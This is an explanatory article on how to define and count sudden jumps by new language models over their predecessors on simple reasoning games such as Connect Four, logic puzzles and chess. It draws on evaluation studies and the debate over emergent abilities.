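# How often a new language model jumps ahead of its predecessor on simple reasoning games

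## Model releases, simple reasoning games and base rates

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Developers release new models every few months, and each time people try them on small games and puzzles that the older model failed, such as Connect Four or a Sudoku. Sometimes the new model suddenly succeeds, and people take this as a sign that AI in general has advanced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a model released in September 2026, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, a foundation that builds such tests. Kamradt called the model's play on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, a "meaningful step change in frontier-model performance".

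A new model makes a qualitative jump when it often succeeds at a game that its predecessor mostly failed. The questions here are how often such jumps happen, whether the results of earlier releases predict them, and what a jump on one game shows about a model's other abilities. Nobody appears to have published a standard figure for how often jumps happen, so anyone who wants one has to decide what counts as a case and then count the cases.

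### Releases and successors

A developer releases a model when it lets outsiders use a particular trained version. Releases often happen in stages. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, then over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and to programmers, who use the model from their own software through an interface called an API.

Developers number their models much as software companies number programs, and small steps are called point releases. OpenAI followed GPT-5 with two of these, GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 on December 11, according to SunStar's *OpenAI releases new upgraded version of its GPT-5 model amid intensifying competition* (2025). In June 2026 OpenAI changed its scheme so that the number marks the generation and the names Sol, Terra and Luna mark tiers, from the flagship down to the cheapest, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).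 Each tier can advance on its own schedule.

The increase in a model's version number is a poor guide to how much has changed. OpenAI presented GPT-5.6 Sol, an increase of 0.1, as "a next-generation model". Ten weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

"Successor" can mean three things. It can mean the product of a new training run, in which the developer repeats pretraining, the long and expensive first stage where a model learns from raw text. OpenAI credited GPT-6 Astra partly to major investment in pretraining. A successor can also be a point release, which may be the previous model with some further training, though outsiders usually can't tell. Or it can be a reasoning version of an existing model, trained to work through a problem at length before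 it answers. GPT-5.2 came out in Instant, Thinking and Pro versions at once, and a tester who compares an older Instant with a newer Thinking combines the effect of the upgrade with the effect of switching versions.

Tiers make it even harder to identify a model's predecessor. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, because only the Sol tier had a 6.1 model. GPT-6 Astra is a harder case because the June naming scheme had no Astra tier. Its nearest predecessor is probably GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that summer, but that is a judgment call.

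The most workable definition treats two consecutive releases in the same developer's model line as predecessor and successor. Some ambiguity remains, but testers must name the line and the two models.

### What makes a game simple

A simple reasoning game has short rules and a result that a program can check, and it requires little outside knowledge. In Connect Four, for example, two players use an upright grid of six rows and seven columns. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes the rest of the game in three short rules. Players take turns dropping a disc into a column, where it falls to the lowest empty cell. Players may not use a full column. The first player to line up four discs horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins.

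Connect Four has short rules but is hard to play well. It has about 4.5 trillion legal positions, according to *Surgical Post-Training* (2026). The player who moves first can always force a win, but perfect defence can delay it until move 41, when only one cell of the board is still empty. Because there are so many positions, testers can have a program generate ones that the model is very unlikely to have seen in its training text, so a correct move is less likely to be memorised.

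Simple games are attractive as tests mainly because the results are easy to check, whereas an essay needs a judge, and judges disagree. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) chose tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Nim (a game of taking stones from piles) because the rules alone settle who won. For the smaller games, a solver can also grade every move. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave models the formal rules of 35 games and asked what the board would look like after a given move, using a simulator to produce the right answer, instead of scoring wins and losses.

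Simple reasoning games also make it easy to compare models with people. A casual player can master the three games that Rada and Lisý used, and people can try an unfamiliar puzzle without a degree. For its human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for puzzle skill, and paid them $115 per 90-minute session, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

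Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which introduced a public arena where models play each other, claims that games give a clear signal of success and "a robust signal" of the models' "general problem-solving intelligence". The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second is much bigger, and a clear win at Connect Four doesn't establish it.

### One turn of Connect Four

Topsakal, Edell and Harper (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions*, built a web program that lets models play one another. The models they tested are long out of date, but the method is still a good illustration. On every turn the program sends the model a text with eight parts:

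1. the rules of the game
2. an explanation of how the text depicts the board
3. the current board
4. the model's role (first or second player) and a request for its next move
5. the format for the answer
6. a list of what makes a move invalid
7. a warning, if the model's last move was invalid, with the reason
8. the number of invalid moves so far, and how many remain before disqualification

In one version of the test the board consists of letters: R for the first player's red discs, Y for the second player's yellow ones, and e for an empty cell. A position near the end of a short game might look like this:

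```
eeeeeee
eeeeeee
eeeeeee
eeeeeee
eeYYeee
eYRRRee
```

Red is to move and has three discs side by side on the bottom row. Yellow has blocked the left end, but a disc in the sixth column from the left would give Red four in a row. The model must return its move in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled values, without commentary, so a winning answer is only a few characters long. The program reads the move, places the disc and records a win for Red.

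In Connect Four, if the model names a nonexistent eighth column or adds a sentence of explanation to its move, the program rejects the answer, gives the reason and prompts the model again. A player that makes more than six invalid moves forfeits the game, so a model can lose even if its opponent hasn't played better.

One game is weak evidence, because the same model can answer the same request differently on different runs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt a trial and recommends running several. Topsakal and colleagues ran every pairing five times with each player moving first and reported the share of wins. In Connect Four, when the program listed the moves as coordinates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved first against six other models and a player that moved at random. It won 88.57% of those games, which works out to 31 of 35.

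The scoring method can also change which model ranks higher. Ramp Labs' *Which Language Model Masters Connect Four?* reports points totals and Elo ratings from a tournament in which most pairs played two games. (Elo, which comes from chess, gives more credit for beating a strong opponent.) The smaller of two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B, scored 3 points in 16 games, and the larger, gpt-oss-120B, scored 2. Yet the larger model has a slightly higher Elo rating, probably because it took its points from stronger opponents. With so few games per pair, the table can't reliably show which of the two is better at Connect Four.

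An opponent that is too weak or too strong can hide differences between models, because their scores all end up near the highest or lowest possible. Rada and Lisý had three leading models of the time, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, play Connect Four against two opponents. Each model won all 10 games against an opponent that moved at random and none of 10 against a search program, which picks its moves by playing out thousands of simulated continuations. A much stronger successor would still win all 10 games against random moves, and it might improve a great deal before it won a single game against the search program.

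The models that won no games still performed differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 13.9 moves on average before its games ended, and GLM-5.2 made only 6.2. Ten games is also a small sample. By Rada and Lisý's 95% intervals, a model that won 0 out of 10 could have a true win rate as high as 28%.

A score of zero may also reflect a broken task. Anthropic warns that this is the usual cause when a leading model fails every one of many trials. Here the zeros look genuine, because the same models beat the random player every time, so they could evidently read the board and make legal moves. But if a later model succeeds where an earlier one scored zero, evaluators should check that the earlier model had a fair chance.

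### Reasoning effort and harness

Many current models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much. OpenAI's developer guide lists levels from "none" to "max", though not every model supports every level.

A model's effort setting can matter more than the choice of model. Rada and Lisý tested two small models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, at tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. At high effort, nano chose a best move 88% of the time and mini 92%. At low effort, nano's rate was 15 points lower.

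Default reasoning settings change between models, so leaving the setting alone doesn't solve the problem. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a page of technical documentation, gives "medium" as the default for OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 and "none" for GPT-5.1 itself. A tester who ran GPT-5 and then GPT-5.1 with default settings therefore compared a model that was reasoning with one that wasn't. According to the documentation for testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), xAI's Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 default to high effort and offer no way to switch reasoning off.

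A harness is the software around the model during a test. In the Connect Four example, it drew the board, sent the text, read the answer and enforced the rules. It also controls what the model can remember from one move to the next. Anthropic points out that a test of a model acting in such a set-up measures the model and the harness together.

The harness's effect on a model's score is easy to underrate. In one chess competition, illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure to explain why people write harnesses that block such moves. These harnesses remove one way of losing without changing the model. Memory can matter as much. ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 98.6% when the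 harness also preserved its hidden reasoning.

A fair comparison therefore needs a matched pair: a predecessor and a successor on the same tasks with the same settings.

### Base rates and reference classes

If a train was late on 10 of the last 50 working days, a reasonable starting estimate is that it has a 20% chance of being late tomorrow. This is a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened.

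It can be hard to decide which past cases are comparable. Suppose the forecast is for snow. It snowed on 5 of those 50 days, and the train was late on 3 of them, which gives 60%. The set of past cases that the commuter counts is called the reference class. All 50 days and the 5 snowy days are both sensible classes, but they give very different answers. The snowy days are more like tomorrow, but five is a small sample. No formula picks the right class, so the best the commuter can do is say which one they used and check how much the answer changes with another.

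Each case compares a model with its predecessor on one game. In an imaginary game, GPT-5 nearly always lost and GPT-6 Astra nearly always wins. Counting whole generations gives one jump in one step. But GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 came in between, which makes at least six steps. If the improvement arrived all at once, the rate is at most one in six. There may be no jump at all if each release improved a little.

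The choice of games also affects the rate. If the predecessor already wins nearly every game, the new model can't jump ahead, so a collection made up mostly of easy games like tic-tac-toe will produce a low rate however much the models improve. Collecting cases from posts about a new release inflates the rate, because people post the games that the new model suddenly won and seldom those on which nothing changed.

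## What counts as a qualitative jump

The base rate depends just as much on how large a change has to be to count as a jump. Two people reading the same table of scores will disagree about which borderline cases went "from mostly failing to often succeeding" until they agree on numerical cutoffs. There are four common ways to set the threshold, and each gives a strange answer on at least one hard case.

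### Crossing a fixed threshold

The simplest rule is to pick a solve rate, such as 10%, and count a jump whenever the predecessor is below it and the successor reaches it. Anyone can apply this rule, and a tester who picks the threshold in advance can't adjust it to fit the results.

A threshold for a qualitative jump is hard to apply because scores often land close to it. Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, gave 51 models 300 logic puzzles, 15 from each of 20 types such as Sudoku. In the basic version of the test, a model had to produce the whole solution in one answer. GPT-5.2 at medium effort solved 9.3% of the puzzles (28), GPT-5.2 Pro 9.7% (29), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning 10.3% (31). A 10% threshold puts the Claude model in a different class from the other two because of two or three puzzles. If a model's true solve rate is 10%, chance alone will typically move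 its score on 300 puzzles by about 1.7 percentage points in either direction, so these results don't show any difference between the three.

The threshold also excludes gains that start above it. An improvement from 12% to 90% doesn't count as a jump because it starts above 10%.

### Gaining a set number of points

A second rule requires a gain of at least x percentage points. If x is 10, the step from 9.7% to 10.3% no longer counts, but the step from 12% to 90% does.

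A large gain can also come from raising the same model's reasoning effort. In Waugh's test, GPT-5.2 solved one puzzle in 300 with reasoning switched off and 27.0% at its highest effort setting, a gain of almost 27 points. The rule therefore only makes sense when both models are run at matching reasoning settings.

A threshold in percentage points also works poorly for low scores. GPT-5.2 solved 1 puzzle with no reasoning and 28 with medium effort, but this gain is only 9 points, so it falls below the threshold. A rise from 60% to 70% meets the threshold, even though the older model already succeeded more than half the time.

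### Departing from the earlier trend

A 20-point gain is startling if scores have been flat for two years, but not if every recent release has gained 20 points. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden advances in the history of technology, measures a jump in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. An invention that now takes it to 800 adds 200 units, or 100 years of progress at that rate. Five of those years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of 100 years or more large. It also judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be robust.

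How far an advance jumps ahead of the trend depends on which curve one fits to the earlier data. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern*, an enormous passenger ship of the 1850s, came about 400 years early. If they had been growing hyperbolically, which steepens even faster, it came 11 or 13 years early, depending on how one measures size. Some famous advances are only small jumps by this measure. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current wave of AI, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in the contest's previous results.

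The problem is worse for games. Suppose a line of models scores 2%, 4%, 8% and then 40%, with six months between releases. On a straight line, the old rate was six points a year, so the last release represents more than five years of progress and arrived nearly five years early. If the trend was instead a doubling every six months, the fivefold rise represents about 14 months of progress, and the release was eight months early. On that doubling trend, even a perfect score would have been only about 16 months early, so no release could reach AI Impacts' ten-year mark. If all the earlier models scored zero, the old rate is zero, and a model that solves a single puzzle is infinitely many years early.

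Calendar time may not be the right measure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, which assume "approximate continuity". This means that general AI capabilities won't make large discontinuous jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. The assumption explicitly places no limit on progress per year. If a developer uses ten times as much computing power on a successor, a big improvement may break sharply from the trend over time but still fit the trend relative to computing power. Outsiders seldom know how much computing power a release took, so they usually have to measure progress against time.

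### Succeeding at a new kind of task

The everyday meaning of "qualitative" best fits a change in the kind of thing a model can do, such as solving a type of puzzle that no model had solved before. In Waugh's test, none of the 51 models solved any sashigane, heyawake or shakashaka puzzle in one answer. When Waugh let models move step by step, with a tool that checked the board and reported which rule they had broken, they solved at least one puzzle of each type.

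Under a literal reading of the definition, these results count as three jumps, but the change was in the harness. The success was also slight, since the best model solved only one puzzle in 15 (6.7%) in each of heyawake and shakashaka.

Whether a success counts as new also depends on how finely the tester sorts the puzzles into types. If a model solves a full-size Sudoku and its predecessors solved only smaller ones, that is a new kind of success only if the tester treats each grid size as a separate type. With narrow enough types, almost every release will solve some type for the first time. New kinds of success are therefore hard to count, though still worth reporting.

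### Emergence

Researchers were debating sudden abilities, which they called emergent, well before the current models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The score stays close to random guessing as the models get bigger, then climbs well above it at some size. Because the score is flat before the climb, nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

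GPT-3's arithmetic is a well-known example of a qualitative jump, but the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, better shows how unpredictable these jumps are. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was partly to blame. Google's PaLM later succeeded without the redesign they had proposed. It had 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about three times as many as GPT-3.

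Wei and colleagues studied emergence by comparing models of different sizes, usually from one family. A successor may differ from its predecessor in size, training text, reasoning training or all of these, so a jump between releases can have causes other than size and isn't necessarily emergence in this sense. The dispute about whether emergence is real still matters for games because it is mostly about scoring.

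### The scoring objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the sudden rises come from the researchers' choice of score. A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits, and its chance of getting each token right tends to rise smoothly with the model's size. But an exact-match score gives credit only if every token is right, and a multiple-choice score gives credit only if the model rates the correct option highest, no matter how small the margin. More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under one of these two scores.

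*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how gradual improvement can produce a sudden jump in test results. It gives each model an underlying score Z, which can take any value, and sets a pass mark τ. An all-or-nothing test measures only P(Z > τ), the probability that the model passes. Z can rise slowly for years while the pass rate stays near zero. When the typical Z reaches τ, the pass rate rises sharply within a few models.

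Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by keeping the models' answers and changing only the score. They had models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers rose suddenly. When they instead counted the token changes needed to correct each answer, the improvement was gradual. They also wrote more test questions, and small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance.

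The researchers also created apparent jumps by changing how they scored networks. Small image-recognition networks improve smoothly at reading single handwritten digits. When the researchers gave credit only if a network read every digit in a set correctly, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

*Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) had models fill in unusual Sudokus a few digits at a time and stopped each attempt at the first wrong digit. No model with a full set of results on the 9×9 grids completed any of them, but Gemini 2.5 Pro placed an average of 1.8 correct digits before its first mistake, compared with 1.1 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.3 for GPT-4.1. As in the Connect Four games that every model lost, the zeros hid real differences. However, 1.8 digits is so far from a finished grid that it gives little indication of when a model would first complete one.

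### Thirty correct steps

Suppose a puzzle needs 30 correct steps, any mistake ruins it, and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The model then solves the puzzle with probability p^30.

| Chance of getting each step right (p) | Average correct steps out of 30 | Puzzles solved (p^30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 24.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 27.0 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 21% |
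| 0.97 | 29.1 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 74% |

When a model's per-step accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.97, it gets about two more steps right per puzzle, and its solve rate rises from 4% to 40%. At 0.80, it gets four steps out of five right but solves only about one puzzle in 800, so a tester with 100 puzzles would most likely see it solve none.

The jump is real for someone who needs the whole puzzle solved, because a Sudoku with two wrong digits has still failed. A model that finishes 40% of them is useful in a way that one that finishes 4% isn't. Wei replies to the scoring objection this way in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and wouldn't help the person who asked.

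The same rise is poor evidence of a sudden change inside the model. Going from 0.90 to 0.97 may mean that the new model has learned a better method, or only that it uses the old one with fewer mistakes. Both would produce the same two solve rates, so a tester has to look at the individual steps to tell which happened. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) gives the analogy of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to almost certain over a short period.

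Real models don't follow the formula exactly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic to calculate that a model has an even chance of completing about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake. That gives roughly 7 steps at p = 0.90, 23 at 0.97 and 69 at 0.99. They then tested models on a task in which each turn named a word, and the model had to look up the word's number in a list and add it to a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step. But for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99%, that would not have happened until turn 69.

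Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the models were more likely to make mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones. Earlier mistakes didn't have this effect on models that reason before answering. A reasoning model can also notice and fix an error before answering, so one wrong step doesn't necessarily ruin the puzzle. The 30-step calculation therefore shows how a small improvement can produce a large jump, but we can't use it to infer a model's step accuracy from its solve rate.

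### Replies and later tests

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some previously reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that language models may still have real ones. Even this limited claim has drawn objections.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, think the token-counting score is a bad measure of arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487, which is 9724, the score counts only one correction, although the answer is off by 7,000. They also point out that some of the curves look smooth because they are plotted on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% takes up no more room than a rise from 1% to 10%. They argue that a jump of that size is still there when the curve looks smooth.

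Berti and colleagues' strongest criticism is of the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues, who doubt emergence, used to search BIG-Bench for it. The formula compares the total rise in score with the typical step between neighbouring models. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a value of 8.5. According to Berti and colleagues, the threshold for emergence was 100, so the test would miss the step from 20% to 90%, which most people would call a jump.

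Other researchers have found jumps that remain under a smoother score. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Du and colleagues tested models of three sizes on two exam-style benchmarks, using the probability each model gave to the right answer. Performance still rose suddenly when the models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. The models in that paper were small, so the result shows that such changes can happen but is little evidence of how often they happen in a commercial release.

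The evidence against sharp jumps is broader but less precise. Sun and Wang, whose work Berti and colleagues also summarise, analysed leaderboard results for thousands of open models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. But averaging over so many models from different developers could easily hide a jump within one model line.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that luck plays a large part in sudden jumps. Developers start training from random numbers, and a different start can produce a different model. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on addition from 200 different starts at each size, using numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, some models could do the longer sums and others mostly couldn't, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size,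 but anyone who trained just one model at each size could see a sudden leap if one model happened to fail and the next size up happened to succeed.

The two groups remained when the researchers switched to a continuous error score. They found the same split when they scrambled the last layer of a small Qwen model in 80 different ways and retrained it on multiple-choice questions. Some retrained copies of the half-billion-parameter version could follow the answer format and others couldn't, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version learned the format every time.

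If this holds for large models, a successor's jump on one game may partly reflect a lucky training run, and a second run of the same recipe might have shown no jump. Nobody can easily check, because training a leading model dozens of times would cost too much.

By November 2026 the middle position looked strongest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not all, since sharp transitions also appear in continuous scores and in models' internal representations. According to the review, it is still unclear which visible jumps reflect a real change of mechanism. For a jump on a single game, it is sensible to assume that the solve rate exaggerates how suddenly the model changed until partial scores confirm or overturn that.

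### Three working tests

For counting, three tests are precise enough to apply to published scores, and a count should report them separately because they often disagree.

- **Ten-point gain:** the successor's solve rate is at least 10 percentage points higher than the predecessor's.
- **Crossing 10%:** the predecessor solves less than 10% and the successor solves 10% or more.
- **Fourfold rise:** the successor solves at least four times as large a share as the predecessor, and chance doesn't easily explain the difference.

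The numbers 10 and 4 are conventions, and anyone counting carefully would try others. A reasonable convention for "easily" is the usual 5% level, meaning that if the two models were equally good, a difference at least as lopsided as the one observed should turn up less than 5% of the time. This condition matters most when scores are near zero. GPT-5.2 solved 1 of Waugh's 300 puzzles without reasoning and 7 at low effort. That is a sevenfold rise, but two equally good players would split eight successes at least that unevenly about 7% of the time, so it doesn't qualify. When the predecessor scored zero, any success is an infinite multiple, so only the chance condition can rule out a jump. If each model plays ten games and the predecessor wins none, the successor has to win at least five to pass.

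The table applies the tests to four comparisons. The first and last use Waugh's single-answer results. The first compares models from different developers, so it only illustrates the arithmetic. The 40% and 74% figures come from the 30-step example. The remaining comparison is hypothetical, with 300 puzzles per model.

| Older or lower score | Newer or higher score | Ten-point gain | Crosses 10% | Fourfold rise |
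|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, 9.7% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, 10.3% | no | yes | no |
| p = 0.97, 40% | p = 0.99, 74% | yes | no | no |
| Imaginary model, 1% | Its successor, 6% | no | no | yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 4.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20.0% | yes | yes | yes |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only real successor in the table, and its gain passes all three tests. When Waugh let the models check the board as they went, Gemini 3 Pro solved 13.3% of its puzzles and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 33.3% of a wider set. This gain is larger in percentage points than the one in the table, but it passes only one test because the older model already scored above 10% and the newer model's score was only two and a half times as high.

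All three tests assume that the score is a solve rate, but some scores aren't. The ARC-AGI-3 score, for example, also depends on how many actions a model takes.

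## Jumps and missing jumps on simple tasks, 2020 to 2025

The best-known early jump on a simple task is GPT-3's arithmetic. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI tested the model and smaller versions of it on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. The prompt included some solved examples, and only exactly correct answers counted. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) singles out three-digit addition. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of these problems right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the full 175-billion version got 80%.

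The step from 8% to 80% passes all three working tests, but it is between two sizes of GPT-3, not two successive releases. The previous release, GPT-2, was about a hundred times smaller than the full GPT-3. Versions of GPT-3 that small scored under 1%, so GPT-2 would probably have failed too, and the change from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would count as a jump. OpenAI also had no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters. One with 50 billion might have scored 30% or 40%, which would have split the step into two smaller ones.

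Memorisation doesn't explain the result. OpenAI searched GPT-3's training text for the three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model also made mistakes such as not carrying a 1, which suggests it was calculating its answers.

The same increase in size didn't produce a jump on every task. Even the full model got only about 25% of four-digit sums right, and about 10% of five-digit ones. OpenAI also gave the models five kinds of word puzzle, such as unscrambling an anagram or removing stray punctuation from between a word's letters. Scores mostly rose smoothly with size, up to 67% on the punctuation puzzle and 15% on the harder of two kinds of anagram. No version could reverse the letters of a word. A tester could therefore have reported a breakthrough or no progress at all, depending on whether they tested only addition or only reversed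 words.

A model's average performance over many tasks rises predictably with size, while its score on one task can stay flat and then shoot up. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than any single day. Even on arithmetic, part of the sudden rise came from all-or-nothing scoring. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that a continuous measure of how well GPT-3 models predicted the correct answer improved smoothly with size.

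### Uneven progress across releases

Tests of successive releases show a less clear pattern. *Evaluating Large Language Models Beyond Textual Understanding with ChildPlay* (Carvalho, Knap and Pollice, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on seven small tasks. Three were board games against an opponent that moved at random. In another, the model named a shape drawn with 1s in a grid of 0s. Two used an invented notation for Lego bricks. In one of these, the model judged whether a construction was valid, meaning that the bricks connected without overlapping, and in the other it wrote valid constructions. In the last task, the model converted a molecule drawn in text characters into SMILES, a standard chemical notation.

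| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship, games won | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Tic-tac-toe, games won | 53% | 77% | 92% |
| Connect Four, games won | 76% | 80% | 80% |
| Shapes, correct | 37% | 92% | 97% |
| Lego, correct judgments | 50% | 51% | 75% |
| Lego, valid constructions | 1% | 2% | 36% |
| Molecules, correct | 1.3% | 6.4% | 5.7% |

The average over all seven tasks rose at each release, from 33% to 45% to 55%, but scores rose at every release on only four of the tasks. Even that count is generous, because GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by only one percentage point on the two Lego tasks, and random guessing would get 50% of the judgments right. GPT-4o's rise from 2% to 36% on Lego constructions is the only step in the table that passes all three working tests.

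That jump depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Carvalho and colleagues tried four temperatures, and the table shows each model's best result. At temperature zero, GPT-4o produced no valid Lego constructions, so there was no jump. The steady rise in tic-tac-toe also disappears at temperature zero, where the three models won 53%, 71% and 50% of their games.

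The flat Connect Four scores probably reflect the opponent more than the models. All the models tended to drop their discs in the middle column, and a random player has only one chance in seven of blocking that column on any turn. This habit wins most games without any planning, but it also loses some, because the models kept choosing the middle column when it was full. In Battleship, the newer models lost by making wrong moves.

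GPT-4o was no more accurate than GPT-4 on the molecules, but its answers were closer to the right molecule. Its best average score for chemical similarity was 0.275, compared with 0.167 for GPT-4.

Carvalho and colleagues used their results to warn against claims of emergent intelligence in GPT models. The warning was fair in 2024, but the leading models that Rada and Lisý tested in 2026 never lost to a random player at Connect Four.

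### Chess ratings and an older model that played better

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess better than GPT-4, despite its lower version number. OpenAI released it in September 2023, six months after GPT-4. It is a completion model, which continues a piece of text, whereas a chat model answers messages. Slatton (2023), who had "totally failed" to build a chess bot on GPT-4, reported that the new model played at around 1800 Elo, the level of a good club player. It also beat the computer scientist Carlini, a casual player, while GPT-4 couldn't get through a full game against Carlini without a few illegal moves.

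Later chat models didn't immediately match GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at chess. In November 2024 a blogger called Dynomight played 13 models against the chess engine Stockfish on its easiest setting. Rauno, who shared the result on a forum, described a huge difference between GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and every other model.

The rating of 1800 came from games against Stockfish at different strengths. In Slatton's games, the model readily beat level 4, which Slatton rated at 1700, and lost respectably to level 5, rated at 2000. Mathieu Acher estimated the rating more systematically in *Debunking the Chessboard*, using hundreds of games between GPT models and engines, and got 1743.

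Under the Elo system, a player rated R can expect this share of the points against an opponent rated S:

1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

Testers play the model against an engine and find the rating that fits the results. A model that takes 75% of the points from an engine rated 1700 gets a rating of about 1890. If the engine's real strength is 1400, both ratings are 300 points too high.

Lunt (2025), in *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, doubts these ratings because they didn't come from games between the models and people with known ratings. Lunt, who had a Chess.com rating of 807, played GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct using Acher's prompt and settings, and won. By the formula, a player rated 1743 should score more than 99% of the points against one rated 807. The result is hard to reconcile with a rating of 1743, although one game is weak evidence and ratings from different sources don't share a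 scale. Lunt also found it odd that a model of that strength made illegal moves in 16% of Acher's games.

Other published chess ratings are even weaker evidence. One leaderboard gave GPT-5 a rating of 1555 based only on games between models, so it can't be compared with a human player's rating. A Reddit post gave GPT-4 a rating of 2400, which came from running Chess.com's analysis tool on a whole game that GPT-4 had written out at once, playing both sides.

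The chess gap between GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and the chat models may have come mostly from the prompt format. According to Willison (2024), Dynomight came to think that recasting a chess game as a chat makes a model play much worse. With a prompt that included three examples of a position and a good answer, GPT-4o played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. If format was the main cause, GPT-4o already had most of the skill, and a tester who used one plain prompt for every model would have mistaken a formatting problem for a loss of ability.

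The next big change came with reasoning models. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models in 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. On every turn a model could retrieve the board or a list of legal moves. Reasoning models won an average of 45.4% of their games, compared with 0.7% for models without reasoning training. GPT-4o won one game, lost two and drew 27. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, won all 30 at medium effort.

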